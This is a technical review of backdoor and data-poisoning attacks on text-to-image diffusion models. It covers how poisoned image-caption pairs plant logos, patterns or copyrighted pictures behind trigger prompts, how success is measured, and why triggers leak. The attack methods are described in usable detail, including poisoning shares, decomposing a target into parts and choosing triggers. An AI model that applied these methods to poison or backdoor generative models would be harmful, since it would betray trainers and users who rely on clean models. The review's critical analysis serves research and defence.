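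Even when the attack replaced the whole content, it succeeded if a model answered yes to a question about what the picture showed, so it didn't have to produce the same picture each time. In principle, an attacker could train the encoder to produce an embedding found by searching with a photograph instead of one computed from a target prompt. Kowalczuk and colleagues' copies suggest that Stable Diffusion v1.4 has embeddings precise enough for this, but the encoder would have to reproduce one of them closely for every triggered prompt. Struppek and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used only prompts as targets, so neither group tested this. In Stable Diffusion 3, the three encoders would also have to produce the right combination of embeddings.

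## Planting the picture through training data alone

In nearly all experiments so far, the attacker could edit the model or choose how to train it. An attacker who contributes only image-caption pairs must rely on the trainer's ordinary loss to link the trigger to the picture.

If the trainer uses every pair equally often, the average loss is

$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}} + p\,L_{\text{poison}}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs that come from the attacker. Zhai and colleagues used a loss of the same form to plant their patch, but they set the two weights themselves and made them equal. An attacker with 100 pairs in a collection of 50,000 gets a weight of 0.002. The clean pairs help to keep the model normal, but the attacker doesn't choose them and can't adjust their influence.

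If only the attacker's pairs contain the trigger, an ideal denoiser would make the same prediction for a triggered prompt at any share $p$ above zero. But real training stops well short of the ideal, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a small share may link the trigger to the picture only weakly.

The trainer can also filter the data. A thousand identical copies of one picture are easy to find and delete. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that trainers are more likely to detect and remove pictures whose captions don't fit them.

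### Mislabelled pictures

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tested the simplest approach, which makes no attempt to get past filters. They stamped a small pattern on pictures of various objects, captioned them all "A photo of a garbage truck", and left the pictures of real garbage trucks unmarked. They then trained Stable Diffusion on all the pictures with the ordinary loss. The method comes from attacks on image classifiers, where the pattern is the trigger. An image generator produces the pattern as part of its output, so the pattern becomes the target and the caption becomes the trigger.

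With 10% of the data poisoned, 54% of the pictures generated for that caption showed some other object with the pattern on it. Another 19% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, and 26% were normal. The training data contained no garbage trucks with the pattern, so the model had linked the pattern to the caption independently of the objects it appeared on. When Pan and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data, most of the pictures with the pattern showed the right object.

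The pattern was also more common in the output than in the training data, an effect called trigger amplification. It appeared in 10% of the training pictures and 73% of the generated ones, but a fairer comparison uses only training pictures with the same caption. If the collection's ten classes are about equal in size, roughly half of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks carried the pattern, so the increase was from about 50% to 73%. Guidance may explain part of this increase, since it exaggerates whatever sets one prompt's pictures apart from the rest.

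Other captions hardly suffered in this test, with an FID of 22.9 both with and without poisoning. The attack did far worse in BackdoorDM, where Lin and colleagues compared it with BadT2I, the patch attack by Zhai and colleagues:

| | Mislabelling | BadT2I |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 34.1% | 99.6% |
| FID on clean prompts | 105.2 | 21.3 |
| Details of clean prompts that appeared in the picture | 19% | 85% |
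| Poisoned examples | 850 | 500 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the difference in results came from the prompts. Pan and colleagues used one sentence template and a few object classes, while the benchmark used more complex descriptions. That may explain the low success rate, but an FID of 105 suggests that the model had broken down in general. The benchmark gives no figures for a model fine-tuned the same way on clean data, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the poisoned data and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

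### Repetition without a trigger

A model can learn something unwanted even from pictures with accurate captions. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. Plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene" then produced pictures containing the toy in all of the examples.

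This follows from the loss, which teaches the model what pictures with a given caption look like. Every picture in this collection contained the toy, so nothing tied it to particular words. If the captions had named the toy, the model could have learned to draw it only when asked, as in ordinary personalisation.

Repetition alone therefore gives the attacker no control over when the target appears. A backdoor needs a contrast, with the target present when the prompt contains the trigger and absent when it doesn't. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues' watermark stopped depending on its trigger when every training pair contained the trigger.

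For advertising, the lack of a trigger is an advantage. Jang and colleagues imagine a company that inserts its logo into some of the pictures in an attractive dataset, leaves the captions unchanged and uploads the result to a sharing site. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on it gets a generator that puts the logo on backpacks and other objects. The researchers tested eight logos that the model had never seen and six real ones, on a large general dataset and on small sets for learning an artistic style, and report high success rates without loss of image quality. The logo adapts to the scene and the style, so the model has learned a design rather than a fixed block of pixels, much as with the symbols that Braun and colleagues planted in autoregressive models.

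### One picture spread over many examples

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* sets a harder task, which is to make a model reproduce a picture that its training data never contained. The imagined victim is a company that keeps copyrighted works out of its training set. The attacker owns the copyright to one picture and wants grounds for a lawsuit. If $F$ is the copy-detection score, $x^{*}$ the target image, $y^{+}$ the trigger prompt and $D_p$ the set of poisoned pictures, the attack has to satisfy

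$$F\big(\hat M(y^{+}),\,x^{*}\big) > 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x\in D_p} F(x,\,x^{*}) < \tau$$

The limit $\tau$ is just below the similarity score of the clean picture most like the target, so every poisoned picture scores lower than at least one clean picture.

The attack, called SilentBadDiffusion, relies on the model's ability to combine things it learned separately, just as it can draw a dog on a bench without having seen that dog on that bench. The attack divides the target into parts, just under five on average, that can each be described by a short phrase. Each poisoned picture contains one of these parts in an otherwise different image, and its caption truthfully includes the matching phrase. The trigger is an ordinary-looking prompt that lists all the phrases. Since no training pair shows the complete set of parts, the formula for a single target doesn't apply.

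The main experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 20 targets in each of two settings. In the first, the model learned to draw Pokémon, and the target was one of the Pokémon pictures, held back from the clean data. In the second, it continued training on general web images, and the targets came from the image service Midjourney. After 100 passes through the data, the researchers generated 100 pictures per target with the trigger prompt and counted those that scored above 0.5:

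| Poisoned share | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 15% | 37.3% | 55.2% |

The prompt alone doesn't seem to explain these results. In the examples shown, the original v1.4 couldn't reproduce the target, even from a prompt optimised to produce it. On clean prompts, the poisoned models had about the same FID and CLIP scores as models fine-tuned on clean data.

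A further test supports the idea that the model assembles the parts. The researchers added similar material for a few other pictures as examples of how parts combine. At a poisoned share of 10%, the best results rose to 66% for Pokémon and 70% for Midjourney. But the attacker also supplied the extra examples, so the true share of planted data was above 10%.

The paper is best known for its claim that a share of 0.2% is enough. This comes from tests with larger sets of clean pictures. In one, the number of poisoned pictures stayed at 118 on average while the clean set grew. In the other, the clean set stayed at 10,000 while the number of poisoned pictures fell. Sorted by share, the two sets of results fit together well:

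| Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures | Poisoned share | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

At a share of 0.2%, about one output in 90 counted as a copy. A single copy may be enough for a lawsuit, and if every target had this success rate, 100 attempts would have about a 68% chance of producing at least one. But the figure is an average over 20 targets, and one easy picture copied 23% of the time would give the same average even if the other 19 were never copied.

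The table also suggests that the share of poisoned pictures matters more than their number, which would make a very large training set harder to poison. The clean pictures came from COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million pairs. Poisoning 0.2% of the whole collection would take about 1.5 million pictures.

The number of passes through the data also matters. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the first copy appeared after an average of 51 passes for Pokémon and 36 for Midjourney. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand downloaded pictures might repeat them that often, which makes them a more plausible victim than a company that trains on hundreds of millions of pictures and is unlikely to show the model each one so many times.

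The threat is further limited because the attacker needs control over captions as well as images. Captions are harder to change, according to the paper, because trainers may already have downloaded them. The target must also split into parts that words can describe, which suits a cartoon character but not a QR code or an abstract texture. The poisoned pictures also aren't entirely innocent. For Pokémon, the one closest to each target scored 0.44 on average, close to the 0.47 for the Getty Images example that the paper cites as a real dispute.

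Jang and colleagues also mention an attack by Lu and colleagues on people who personalise a model with a few photographs. Poisoned photographs make Textual Inversion or DreamBooth produce a copyrighted picture instead of the expected subject in response to a trigger.

### Ten poisoned samples

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report success rates above 90% with only ten poisoned samples and say that the target can be any image. The attacker in their experiments runs the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that poisoning the data alone would work with so few samples. The training set consisted of the ten poisoned pairs and three clean ones, making it 77% poisoned, and the model was trained on it for hundreds of passes. SilentBadDiffusion, by comparison, failed completely with six poisoned pairs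 among 10,000 clean ones, so the number of poisoned samples means little without the size of the training set.

The triggers were everyday words, such as "hand" in "an image of a banana and a hand". The five target images were a plain yellow square, a chessboard and three abstract collages that ChatGPT had generated to represent fruit, vehicles and mammals. Dai and colleagues altered each target slightly so that CLIP rated it a better match for the triggered prompt, reasoning that the model would then learn the link more easily. The standard training loss compares noise predictions and doesn't use CLIP's image network, so it isn't obvious that this would help. As measured by CLIP, however, the altered targets succeeded at least as often as the unaltered ones for every model and prompt.

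What counts as success is the weak point. An output passed if CLIP rated it as more similar to the target than to the picture that the original model drew for the clean prompt. It didn't have to be very similar to the target, only closer to it than to an ordinary banana. The rates below are averages over three models and three prompts, with ten images for each combination:

| Target | Altered target | Unaltered target |
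|---|---|---|
| Collage | 100% | 70% |
| Chessboard | 86% | 14% |
| Plain yellow | 58% | 0% |

The claim of more than 90% therefore holds for the collages but not, on average, for the other targets. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to plain images lacking features for the model to learn. CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, may also be unreliable at scoring a yellow square.

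Structural similarity scores also show that the outputs weren't copies. On MS-SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images, the backdoored models scored between 0.13 and 0.32, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the original models. Dai and colleagues write that exact replication isn't achievable, especially for detailed targets. They also asked five people to rate how unrelated each picture was to its prompt, but a picture could get the top score without resembling the target.

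One of the three models was FLUX.1, whose denoiser is a transformer, so this experiment comes closest to testing a fixed target image on that design. However, it shows only that the trigger pulled the output towards the target. The effect on clean prompts is also hard to judge. FID rose by 30% for Stable Diffusion XL and by 25% for FLUX.1 but improved slightly for v1.4, and each figure is based on only 1,000 images.

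### Are stronger models easier to attack?

The title of *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* makes a general claim, and the argument for it is reasonable. If the attack depends on combining parts, a model that is better at combining things should be more vulnerable. The evidence comes from five versions of Stable Diffusion, all with a poisoned share of 10%:

| Version | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney |
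|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| v1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| v1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| v1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| v1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

The last three differ by no more than three percentage points, which is little for 20 targets, so the trend depends mainly on the weakness of the first two. All five share one design and differ mostly in how much further training they had. An outside evaluation cited in the paper rated v1.5 slightly less capable than v1.4, which fits the small dip at the end but is only weak evidence for the trend.

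Other attacks, however, have generally worked less well on newer and larger models. Lin and colleagues found Stable Diffusion v2.0 harder to attack than v1.5 with most methods. EvilEdit's success rate fell from 61% to 53%, and that of BadT2I's object replacement fell from 40% to 8%. They attribute this to the newer model's greater capability and more varied training data, both of which are supposed to help SilentBadDiffusion. In the chessboard tests by Dai and colleagues, the average success rate was 97% on Stable Diffusion v1.4, 90% on the larger XL and 70% on FLUX.1, the largest of the three.

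These results are compatible because the attacks rely on different behavior from the model. Replacing a dog with a cat, or a banana with a chessboard, means overriding what the model has learned about the prompt, which may be harder in a better-trained model. SilentBadDiffusion relies on the model following a detailed prompt correctly, so training that improves this skill also helps the attack. Nobody appears to have tested SilentBadDiffusion on a model much stronger than v1.5, where the claim would matter most.

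## How faithfully the picture is reproduced

Papers on visual-target backdoors measure success rates with very different tests, such as Dai and colleagues' CLIP comparison and SilentBadDiffusion's copy-detection threshold. Neither test requires the output to match the target pixel by pixel.

### Three standards of success

The strictest standard requires the output to match the target image pixel by pixel. A QR code needs a nearly exact match. The usual measure is mean squared error (MSE).

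A recognisable copy is a looser standard. The output may be cropped, blurred or recoloured, but anyone who compares it with the target can tell that it comes from that particular picture. Disputes about copyright or a leaked private photograph usually depend on whether the output meets this standard, and copy-detection scores are designed to measure it.

The loosest standard is that the generated image shows the same kind of content as the target, for example any zebra if the target shows a zebra. A concept-level backdoor only has to meet this standard. Evaluators can check it with class labels, CLIP scores, or yes-or-no questions to a multimodal model.

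An exact copy meets all three standards, but the measures don't correspond to them as closely. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, alternately black (0) and white (1), one pixel to the right makes every pixel wrong. The MSE is then 1, the worst possible value, although hardly anyone would notice the change. A uniform grey picture with the value 0.5 has an MSE of only 0.25 against the same stripes. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, the same shift changes one pixel in eight and the MSE is 0.125. For a picture of a clear sky, it would be almost zero.

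An output can also have a low MSE and still differ visibly from the target. If the texture of a lawn varies by 0.05 above and below its local average, a blur that removes the texture gives an MSE of 0.0025. Deleting black text that covers half a percent of a white page gives 0.005. In *VillanDiffusion*, when the model was trained on Pokémon and the target was a cat, the trigger "latte coffee" had an average MSE of 0.0064, slightly higher than for the deleted text, and 99% of its outputs counted as hits.

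More elaborate measures don't solve the problem of small details. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two pictures, and gives identical pictures a score of 1. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) checked such measures against a program that reads text. They used various autoencoders to compress and rebuild pictures 256 pixels square. UniTok, which stores a picture as discrete codes, left 45% of the words readable, and the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL left 34%. Yet the Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder scored better on pixel error, SSIM and LPIPS.

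Copy-detection scores have a similar weakness. The network is trained to ignore blurring and overprinting, so a high score can't show that a signature is legible or that a QR code scans.

Class labels and CLIP scores can't distinguish two photographs of the same subject, so EvilEditVTA's perfect score with a zebra doesn't show whether the model copied the target picture. Scoring by class label can also mark a correct result as wrong because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a classifier's labels are often more specific than the backdoor's target. For example, the classifier may name a breed when the target is "cat".

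### How the cut-off changes the success rate

To turn MSE into a success rate, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Chou and colleagues define a measure they call the MSE threshold, which marks each output $\hat x$ as a hit or a miss:

$$\mathbb{1}\big(\mathrm{MSE}(\hat x, x^{*}) < \phi\big)$$

Each output scores 1 if its error is below the cut-off $\phi$ and 0 otherwise, and the success rate is the average score. Suppose five outputs have errors of 0.002, 0.004, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.15. The success rate is 40% with a cut-off of 0.01, 60% with 0.05 and 80% with 0.1.

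The cut-off matters less if outputs are either near-copies or complete misses, and some of Chou and colleagues' results look like that. In their tests on faces with a cat as the target, outputs had an average MSE of about 0.004 with the best triggers and about 0.15 without the trigger. The trigger "cat" averaged 0.079, with 53% of outputs passing the cut-off. An even mixture of near-copies and unrelated faces would average 0.077, so the 0.079 could arise without any single output partly resembling the target. The trigger "latte coffee" averaged 0.062 with 64% passing, which fits a similar mixture with slightly more near-copies.

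Their cut-off seems lenient. With "fedora" as the trigger and a picture of a hacker as the target, every output passed, and the average MSE was 0.0117, so $\phi$ must be higher than that. The results for faces also include a row with an empty trigger, apparently for the model without a backdoor, in which 72% of outputs passed. The row has identical figures for the cat and the hacker, so at least one set may be a copying error. If either set is correct, ordinary portraits can pass as the target, and a success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean model.

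Reported reproduction rates also depend on how researchers count outputs. In their study of accidental copying, Kim and colleagues generated 20 pictures for each prompt and classed the prompt as memorised if at least one scored above 0.7 for copy detection. If each picture has a 5% chance of exceeding that score, a prompt has a 64% chance of being classed as memorised. This rule may suit an owner who can query a model repeatedly, but it greatly overstates how often a single query would produce a copy.

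### What the autoencoder can preserve

Even perfect recall doesn't give back the original pixels. If $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder, the result is

$$D(E(x^{*}))$$

which is close to $x^{*}$ but not identical. Some other latent might decode to a slightly better match, but training on the encoded target doesn't look for it.

The loss comes from compression. A colour picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 values. According to *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder reduces a picture of this size to a latent of 4 × 32 × 32, or 4,096 numbers (a 48-fold reduction), while those of Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image keep 16 × 32 × 32, or 16,384 numbers (a 12-fold reduction).

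Papers on autoencoders usually report the error as PSNR, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

so 20 dB is an MSE of 0.01 and 30 dB is 0.001. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, *LoopVAE* (2026) reports 31.3 dB for the Stable Diffusion 3 autoencoder and 32.8 dB for FLUX.1's, equivalent to MSEs of about 0.0007 and 0.0005. Larger latents help. In the family of autoencoders described in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), PSNR rises from 29.7 dB with 8,192 numbers per picture to 32.7 dB with 16,384 and 35.9 dB with 32,768.

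For comparison, BackdoorDM's MSE of 0.001 for a fixed picture of a cat corresponds to a PSNR of 30 dB. Stable Diffusion v1.5 has the smaller latent, so this is probably near the best it could do, and training the denoiser further would help little.

Averages over everyday photographs hide the worst losses. Wu and colleagues measured how many words a program could still read after reconstruction, using only words it had read correctly in the originals. For faces, they compared the vectors that a face-recognition network assigns before and after, with 1 for a perfect match. The first row shows the effect of resizing the pictures without compressing them:

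| Autoencoder | Small words read, 512 pixels | All words read, 512 pixels | All words read, 1,024 pixels | Face similarity, 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 93% | 97% | 98% | 0.93 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 17% | 57% | 68% | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 57% | 82% | 90% | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1 | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.76 |

A planted photograph of a newspaper page would therefore lose much of its small print in Stable Diffusion XL, even if the denoiser reproduced the latent exactly. The figures for faces come from pictures taken in ordinary settings, often with several people. Large portraits are much easier to reproduce. At a resolution of about 1,000 pixels, the Qwen-Image autoencoders reached 36 to 43 dB on a collection of portraits. Autoencoders preserve detail more easily when it covers many pixels, which probably helped keep Zhao and colleagues' QR code readable.

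Researchers disagree somewhat about why autoencoders reproduce text poorly. *i1* (2026) finds that an autoencoder called VA-VAE visibly corrupts letters that the FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image autoencoders reproduce faithfully. It suggests that one reason is VA-VAE's training on ImageNet, which has few pictures with much text. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, however, the autoencoder's design mattered far more than the training data. Adding 230,000 text-rich pictures to ImageNet raised the share of readable words only from 26.0% to 27.5% for one design and from 3.0% to 3.9% for another with stronger compression. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) compares autoencoders with the same compression, 16 numbers per grid cell, on slides, posters and other text-heavy pictures, and still finds differences in quality.

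### Why guidance overshoots the target

Guidance introduces a different kind of error. Let $\hat z_c$ be the estimate of the finished latent implied by the noise prediction with the prompt, $\hat z_\varnothing$ the estimate without it, and $g$ the guidance scale. Since the implied estimate depends linearly on the noise prediction, the guidance formula applies to the estimates as well:

$$\hat z_g = \hat z_\varnothing + g\,(\hat z_c - \hat z_\varnothing)$$

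Suppose the backdoor works perfectly and $\hat z_c$ equals the target latent $z^{*}$. Then

$$\hat z_g = g z^{*} - (g-1)\,\hat z_\varnothing = z^{*} + (g-1)\,(z^{*} - \hat z_\varnothing)$$

The guided estimate equals the target only if $g = 1$ or the unprompted estimate also equals the target. At the first step, the unprompted estimate is close to the average of all training pictures, so a guidance scale of $g = 7.5$ makes the guided estimate overshoot the target by 6.5 times the target's distance from that average.

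This doesn't ruin the picture, because later steps correct most of the error. A small example shows how. Let a "picture" again be a single number, with a target of 2 and $g = 3$. Pictures in general follow a normal distribution with average 0 and variance 1. The proportions of picture and noise are $a = \cos\theta$ and $s = \sin\theta$, and the unprompted estimate is then $a z_t$. The latent starts at 0, and $\theta$ falls from 90° to 0° in ten equal steps. At each step, the sampler works out the noise that goes with the guided estimate and mixes the two again at the next noise level. The guided estimates are

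$$6.0,\; 5.7,\; 4.9,\; 3.7,\; 2.6,\; 1.7,\; 1.3,\; 1.4,\; 1.7,\; 2.0$$

The early overshoot pushes the latent too far. As the noise falls, the unprompted estimate depends more and more on the latent, so it also rises above 2. This makes the correction $(g-1)(2-\hat z_\varnothing)$ negative, which pulls the guided estimate back. By the last step, the latent indicates a value near 2 and the two estimates nearly agree. The result is 2.02, and starting at 1 instead of 0 changes it by less than 0.01.

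Kim and colleagues prove a more general version. The final error is

$$(\hat z_c - z^{*}) + (g-1)\,(\hat z_c - \hat z_\varnothing)$$

with both estimates taken at the last step, so the output is accurate if both have reached the target. They tested the account on pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 had memorised by accident, with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. The first guided estimate was closer to the predicted exaggerated version of the target for memorised prompts than for others. The gap between the prompted and unprompted estimates peaked early and then shrank.

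Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements on a planted picture. The algebra is the same, but the unprompted estimate may behave differently. An accidentally memorised picture is part of the original training data, which the model also learns from with empty captions, whereas a backdoor may teach its picture only with the trigger. The unprompted estimate can still approach the target late in the process, as it does in the small example, where the target has no special place in the general distribution. Whether it gets close enough for an exact copy is unknown, and any remaining gap would exaggerate the features that distinguish the target from the unprompted estimate.

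### Samplers and the number of steps

Samplers follow the denoiser's predictions with different degrees of accuracy. Chou and colleagues compared four on the same backdoored latent diffusion models, which generate faces. The trigger was an image in the starting noise, and 90% of the training examples carried the backdoor:

| Sampler | MSE, cat | SSIM, cat | MSE, hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPC | 0.0003 | 0.993 | 0.0002 |
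| DEIS | 0.0045 | 0.970 | 0.0040 |
| DPM-Solver | 0.0081 | 0.947 | 0.0074 |
| DPM-Solver++ | 0.0106 | 0.930 | 0.0100 |

For the cat, the error varies by a factor of more than 30 across the four samplers. By these averages, only UniPC would succeed with a cut-off of 0.001, UniPC and DEIS with 0.005, and all four with 0.02. The samplers rank in the same order by FID on a model without the backdoor, so much of the difference probably reflects their general accuracy in this set-up rather than anything specific to the planted picture.

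Randomness during sampling had an even larger effect. In tests on CIFAR-10 with half of the data poisoned, Chou and colleagues used a backdoor designed for samplers that add no new noise. With one of these samplers, the MSE for the hat was 0.0000025. As they added more noise at each step, the MSE rose to 0.0005, then 0.055, then 0.148, where the target no longer appeared. A text trigger doesn't change the starting noise, so it should avoid this failure.

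Chou and colleagues compared samplers only with image triggers, and none of the comparisons varied the number of steps. The single-number example suggests that the number of steps matters when guidance is strong. With four steps instead of ten, the guided estimates are 6.0, 4.2, 1.0 and 1.5, so the result is 1.46 instead of 2.02. With two steps, the result is 0. A picture that is accurate after 50 steps may therefore look wrong at a fast setting that uses only a few. A real latent has thousands of dimensions and samplers differ, so the example doesn't show at how many steps the problem would start.

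### Lessons from accidental memorisation

Reproducing a fixed picture on command is a deliberate form of memorisation. Accidental memorisation can also be exact. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) cites large-scale extraction studies in which diffusion models reproduced training pictures verbatim. But accidental recall is uneven. Kim and colleagues used 446 pairs of prompts and training pictures from earlier extraction work, and only 135 of the prompts produced at least one copy in 20 outputs.

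When a prompt makes the model reproduce a memorised picture, the denoiser's predictions show signs of it, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the same mechanism. For memorised prompts, the error of the prompted estimate dropped sharply in the first few steps, while for other prompts it tended to grow. Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) found that the first noise predictions for memorised prompts resemble each other across seeds once the starting noise is subtracted. Kim and colleagues explain that the predictions share a common part if every seed leads to the same estimate of the picture. A large gap between the prompted and unprompted estimates is another sign, but a small gap is inconclusive because the two estimates also agree when neither is near the target.

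These explanations depend on a low training loss for one prompt and its picture, not on how the pair got into the training data. They should therefore apply to a backdoor that trains the denoiser on a fixed target. It is less clear whether they apply when the target is a patch, since most of the picture still varies with the seed, or when the trigger is bound to an embedding that only approximates the photograph. Kim and colleagues tested neither case.

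Studies of training over time help explain why some backdoors give only rough copies. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces. The models' outputs at first became more alike, then diverged with further training as each model produced pictures increasingly similar to its own training set. Kowalczuk and colleagues' search for text embeddings also produced similar content well before near-copies. A backdoor could likewise produce the right kind of content first and a faithful copy later. If so, a success rate based on class labels would level off well before the picture was accurate. Published backdoor experiments seldom track fidelity closely enough during training to check this.

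*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) compared a network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the mathematically ideal denoiser for the same pictures. The network reproduced training pictures, but at low noise levels it treated unfamiliar pictures differently from the ideal denoiser. This suggests that an attacker might be able to make a model recall a planted picture exactly without making it useless for other images.

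A trigger is less likely to reproduce a picture exactly when it is paired with several photographs. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) cites work showing that models with smoothed predictions generate pictures in between their training pictures, and real networks tend to smooth their predictions. A trigger paired with four photographs of the same dog may produce a convincing picture of that dog that matches none of them.

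## When the trigger fires wrongly or stops working

A backdoor that copies its target image perfectly can still be unreliable. The image may appear for prompts that lack the full trigger, which is called trigger leakage, or fail to appear when the trigger is present. An owner who wants to prove where a model came from can try again after a failure. Leakage is a bigger problem because almost all prompts lack the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and 1% of the others produce the target anyway, users will see about 100 unintended copies for every intended one.

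### Captions with nearly the same embedding

Chou and colleagues tested how leakage depends on the choice of trigger. Because their text encoder was frozen, a trigger could affect the picture only through the change it made to the text embedding. They measured this change as the cosine similarity between a caption's embeddings with and without the trigger:

$$\cos\big(E(y),\,E(y\oplus g)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the text encoder, $y$ is the caption and $y\oplus g$ is the caption with the trigger $g$ added. The two captions produced the target at more similar rates when this caption similarity was closer to 1.

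Their appendix gives these rates for captions held back from training. The table covers seven of the ten triggers, with a picture of a cat or of a hacker as the target. In each cell, the first figure is the share of clean captions that produced the target, and the second is the share of triggered ones:

| Trigger | Pokémon, cat | Pokémon, hacker | Faces, cat | Faces, hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
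| anonymous | 18% / 23% | 78% / 88% | 6% / 4% | 2% / 81% |
| sks | 17% / 28% | 76% / 89% | 5% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| cat | 13% / 70% | 65% / 90% | 5% / 53% | 1% / 100% |
| spying | 28% / 65% | 18% / 100% | 7% / 100% | 1% / 100% |
| fedora | 14% / 96% | 12% / 100% | 7% / 100% | 1% / 100% |
| latte coffee | 11% / 99% | 4% / 100% | 4% / 64% | 2% / 100% |
| mignneko | 13% / 100% | 16% / 100% | 7% / 100% | 1% / 100% |

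On the Pokémon captions, "anonymous" has a high caption similarity, and its two rates are close for both targets. Both rates are low with the cat and high with the hacker. A high similarity therefore predicts that the model will treat the two captions alike, but not whether the backdoor will leak or miss.

The lower rates for clean captions may not be leakage, because about 24% of the Pokémon pictures from what appears to be the unaltered model also passed the MSE cut-off. The high rates are stronger evidence of leakage, because FID rises with them. The unaltered Pokémon model had an FID of 50. With the hacker as the target, FID was 57 for "latte coffee", 155 for "cat" and 184 for "anonymous", as pictures of the hacker replaced the Pokémon that the captions described.

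Low similarity doesn't guarantee success either. Chou and colleagues write that "anonymous" has a low similarity on the face captions and works well there. It did work well with the hacker image as the target, but it failed almost completely with the cat. The trigger and captions were the same in both cases, so caption similarity can't explain the difference. With only two target images, it's impossible to tell whether the cause was the picture or the way training happened to go.

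The extreme case shows why the two rates converge. If the trigger didn't change the embedding at all, training would pair the same embedding with both the ordinary picture and the target. An ideal denoiser would then treat them as two possible pictures for one prompt. In the training loss, the ordinary picture has weight $\eta_c$ and the target has weight $\eta_p$, so the target would appear with probability

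$$\frac{\eta_p}{\eta_c+\eta_p}$$

with or without the trigger. Chou and colleagues used equal weights, which would give 50%. Their results for "anonymous" on the Pokémon captions lie well above or below that, so the trained networks did not reach this ideal balance.

If the embeddings differ slightly, the denoiser can in principle tell them apart, but it has to react sharply to a small change. For two embeddings of length 1, the distance between them is

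$$\lVert c-c^{+}\rVert = \sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(c,c^{+}))}$$

The distance is 1 at a similarity of 0.5 and about 0.14 at 0.99. The denoiser's response has to be about seven times as steep to switch from a Pokémon to the hacker over the shorter distance.

### Partial triggers and common words

A trigger made of several words can also fire when a prompt contains only some of them. Zhai and colleagues tested whether ordinary words could replace the invisible character that triggered their corner patch. They used the phrase "I love diffusion", which the text encoder splits into the tokens "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". At first, prompts containing only part of the phrase also produced the patch.

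They then changed the clean training prompts. Half the time, they put some of the trigger's words at the front of a clean prompt, and half the time they put the whole phrase somewhere other than the beginning. In both cases, the loss still compared the model with the frozen original, which draws no patch. After this training, the patch appeared only when a prompt began with the full phrase. The evidence consists of example pictures, so it isn't clear how often the partial phrase set off the patch before or after the change.

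Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with a whole picture as the target. The triggers "[V]" and "A photo of [V]" both produced the watermark image accurately. But with the longer trigger, images generated from ordinary sentences containing its common words also became more like the watermark and no longer reflected the rest of the sentence. The longer trigger would therefore be a poor choice for a watermark, since many people begin a prompt with "a photo of".

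These results occur because prompts that share words, or that differ only by a weak trigger, have similar embeddings, so a response the model learns for one prompt spreads to the others. When the text encoder is frozen, as it was for Chou and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues, the embeddings stay as close as they were before, and the denoiser alone has to learn to distinguish the prompts.

The frozen encoder can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues trained their text encoder along with the denoiser. Their encoder could have moved "A photo of [V]" away from other sentences about photos, but their loss didn't reward this because it included no clean prompts for contrast. Zhai and colleagues changed the training to supply that contrast while keeping the encoder frozen. EvilEdit's protected words have a similar purpose.

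A rare word isn't always a safer trigger than a common one. On the Pokémon captions with the hacker as the target, "sks", which hardly anyone would type, leaked in 76% of cases, while "latte coffee" leaked in only 4%. The result of this test depends on how much the trigger changes the caption's embedding. But captions of Pokémon and faces are unlikely to mention coffee, so the 4% is weak evidence about leakage from a prompt such as "a cup of coffee on a desk".

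### The trigger's position

Requiring the trigger to be in a particular place reduces leakage, but the trigger can then fail when it appears elsewhere in the prompt. After Zhai and colleagues changed the training, "I love diffusion" in the middle of a prompt no longer produced the patch.

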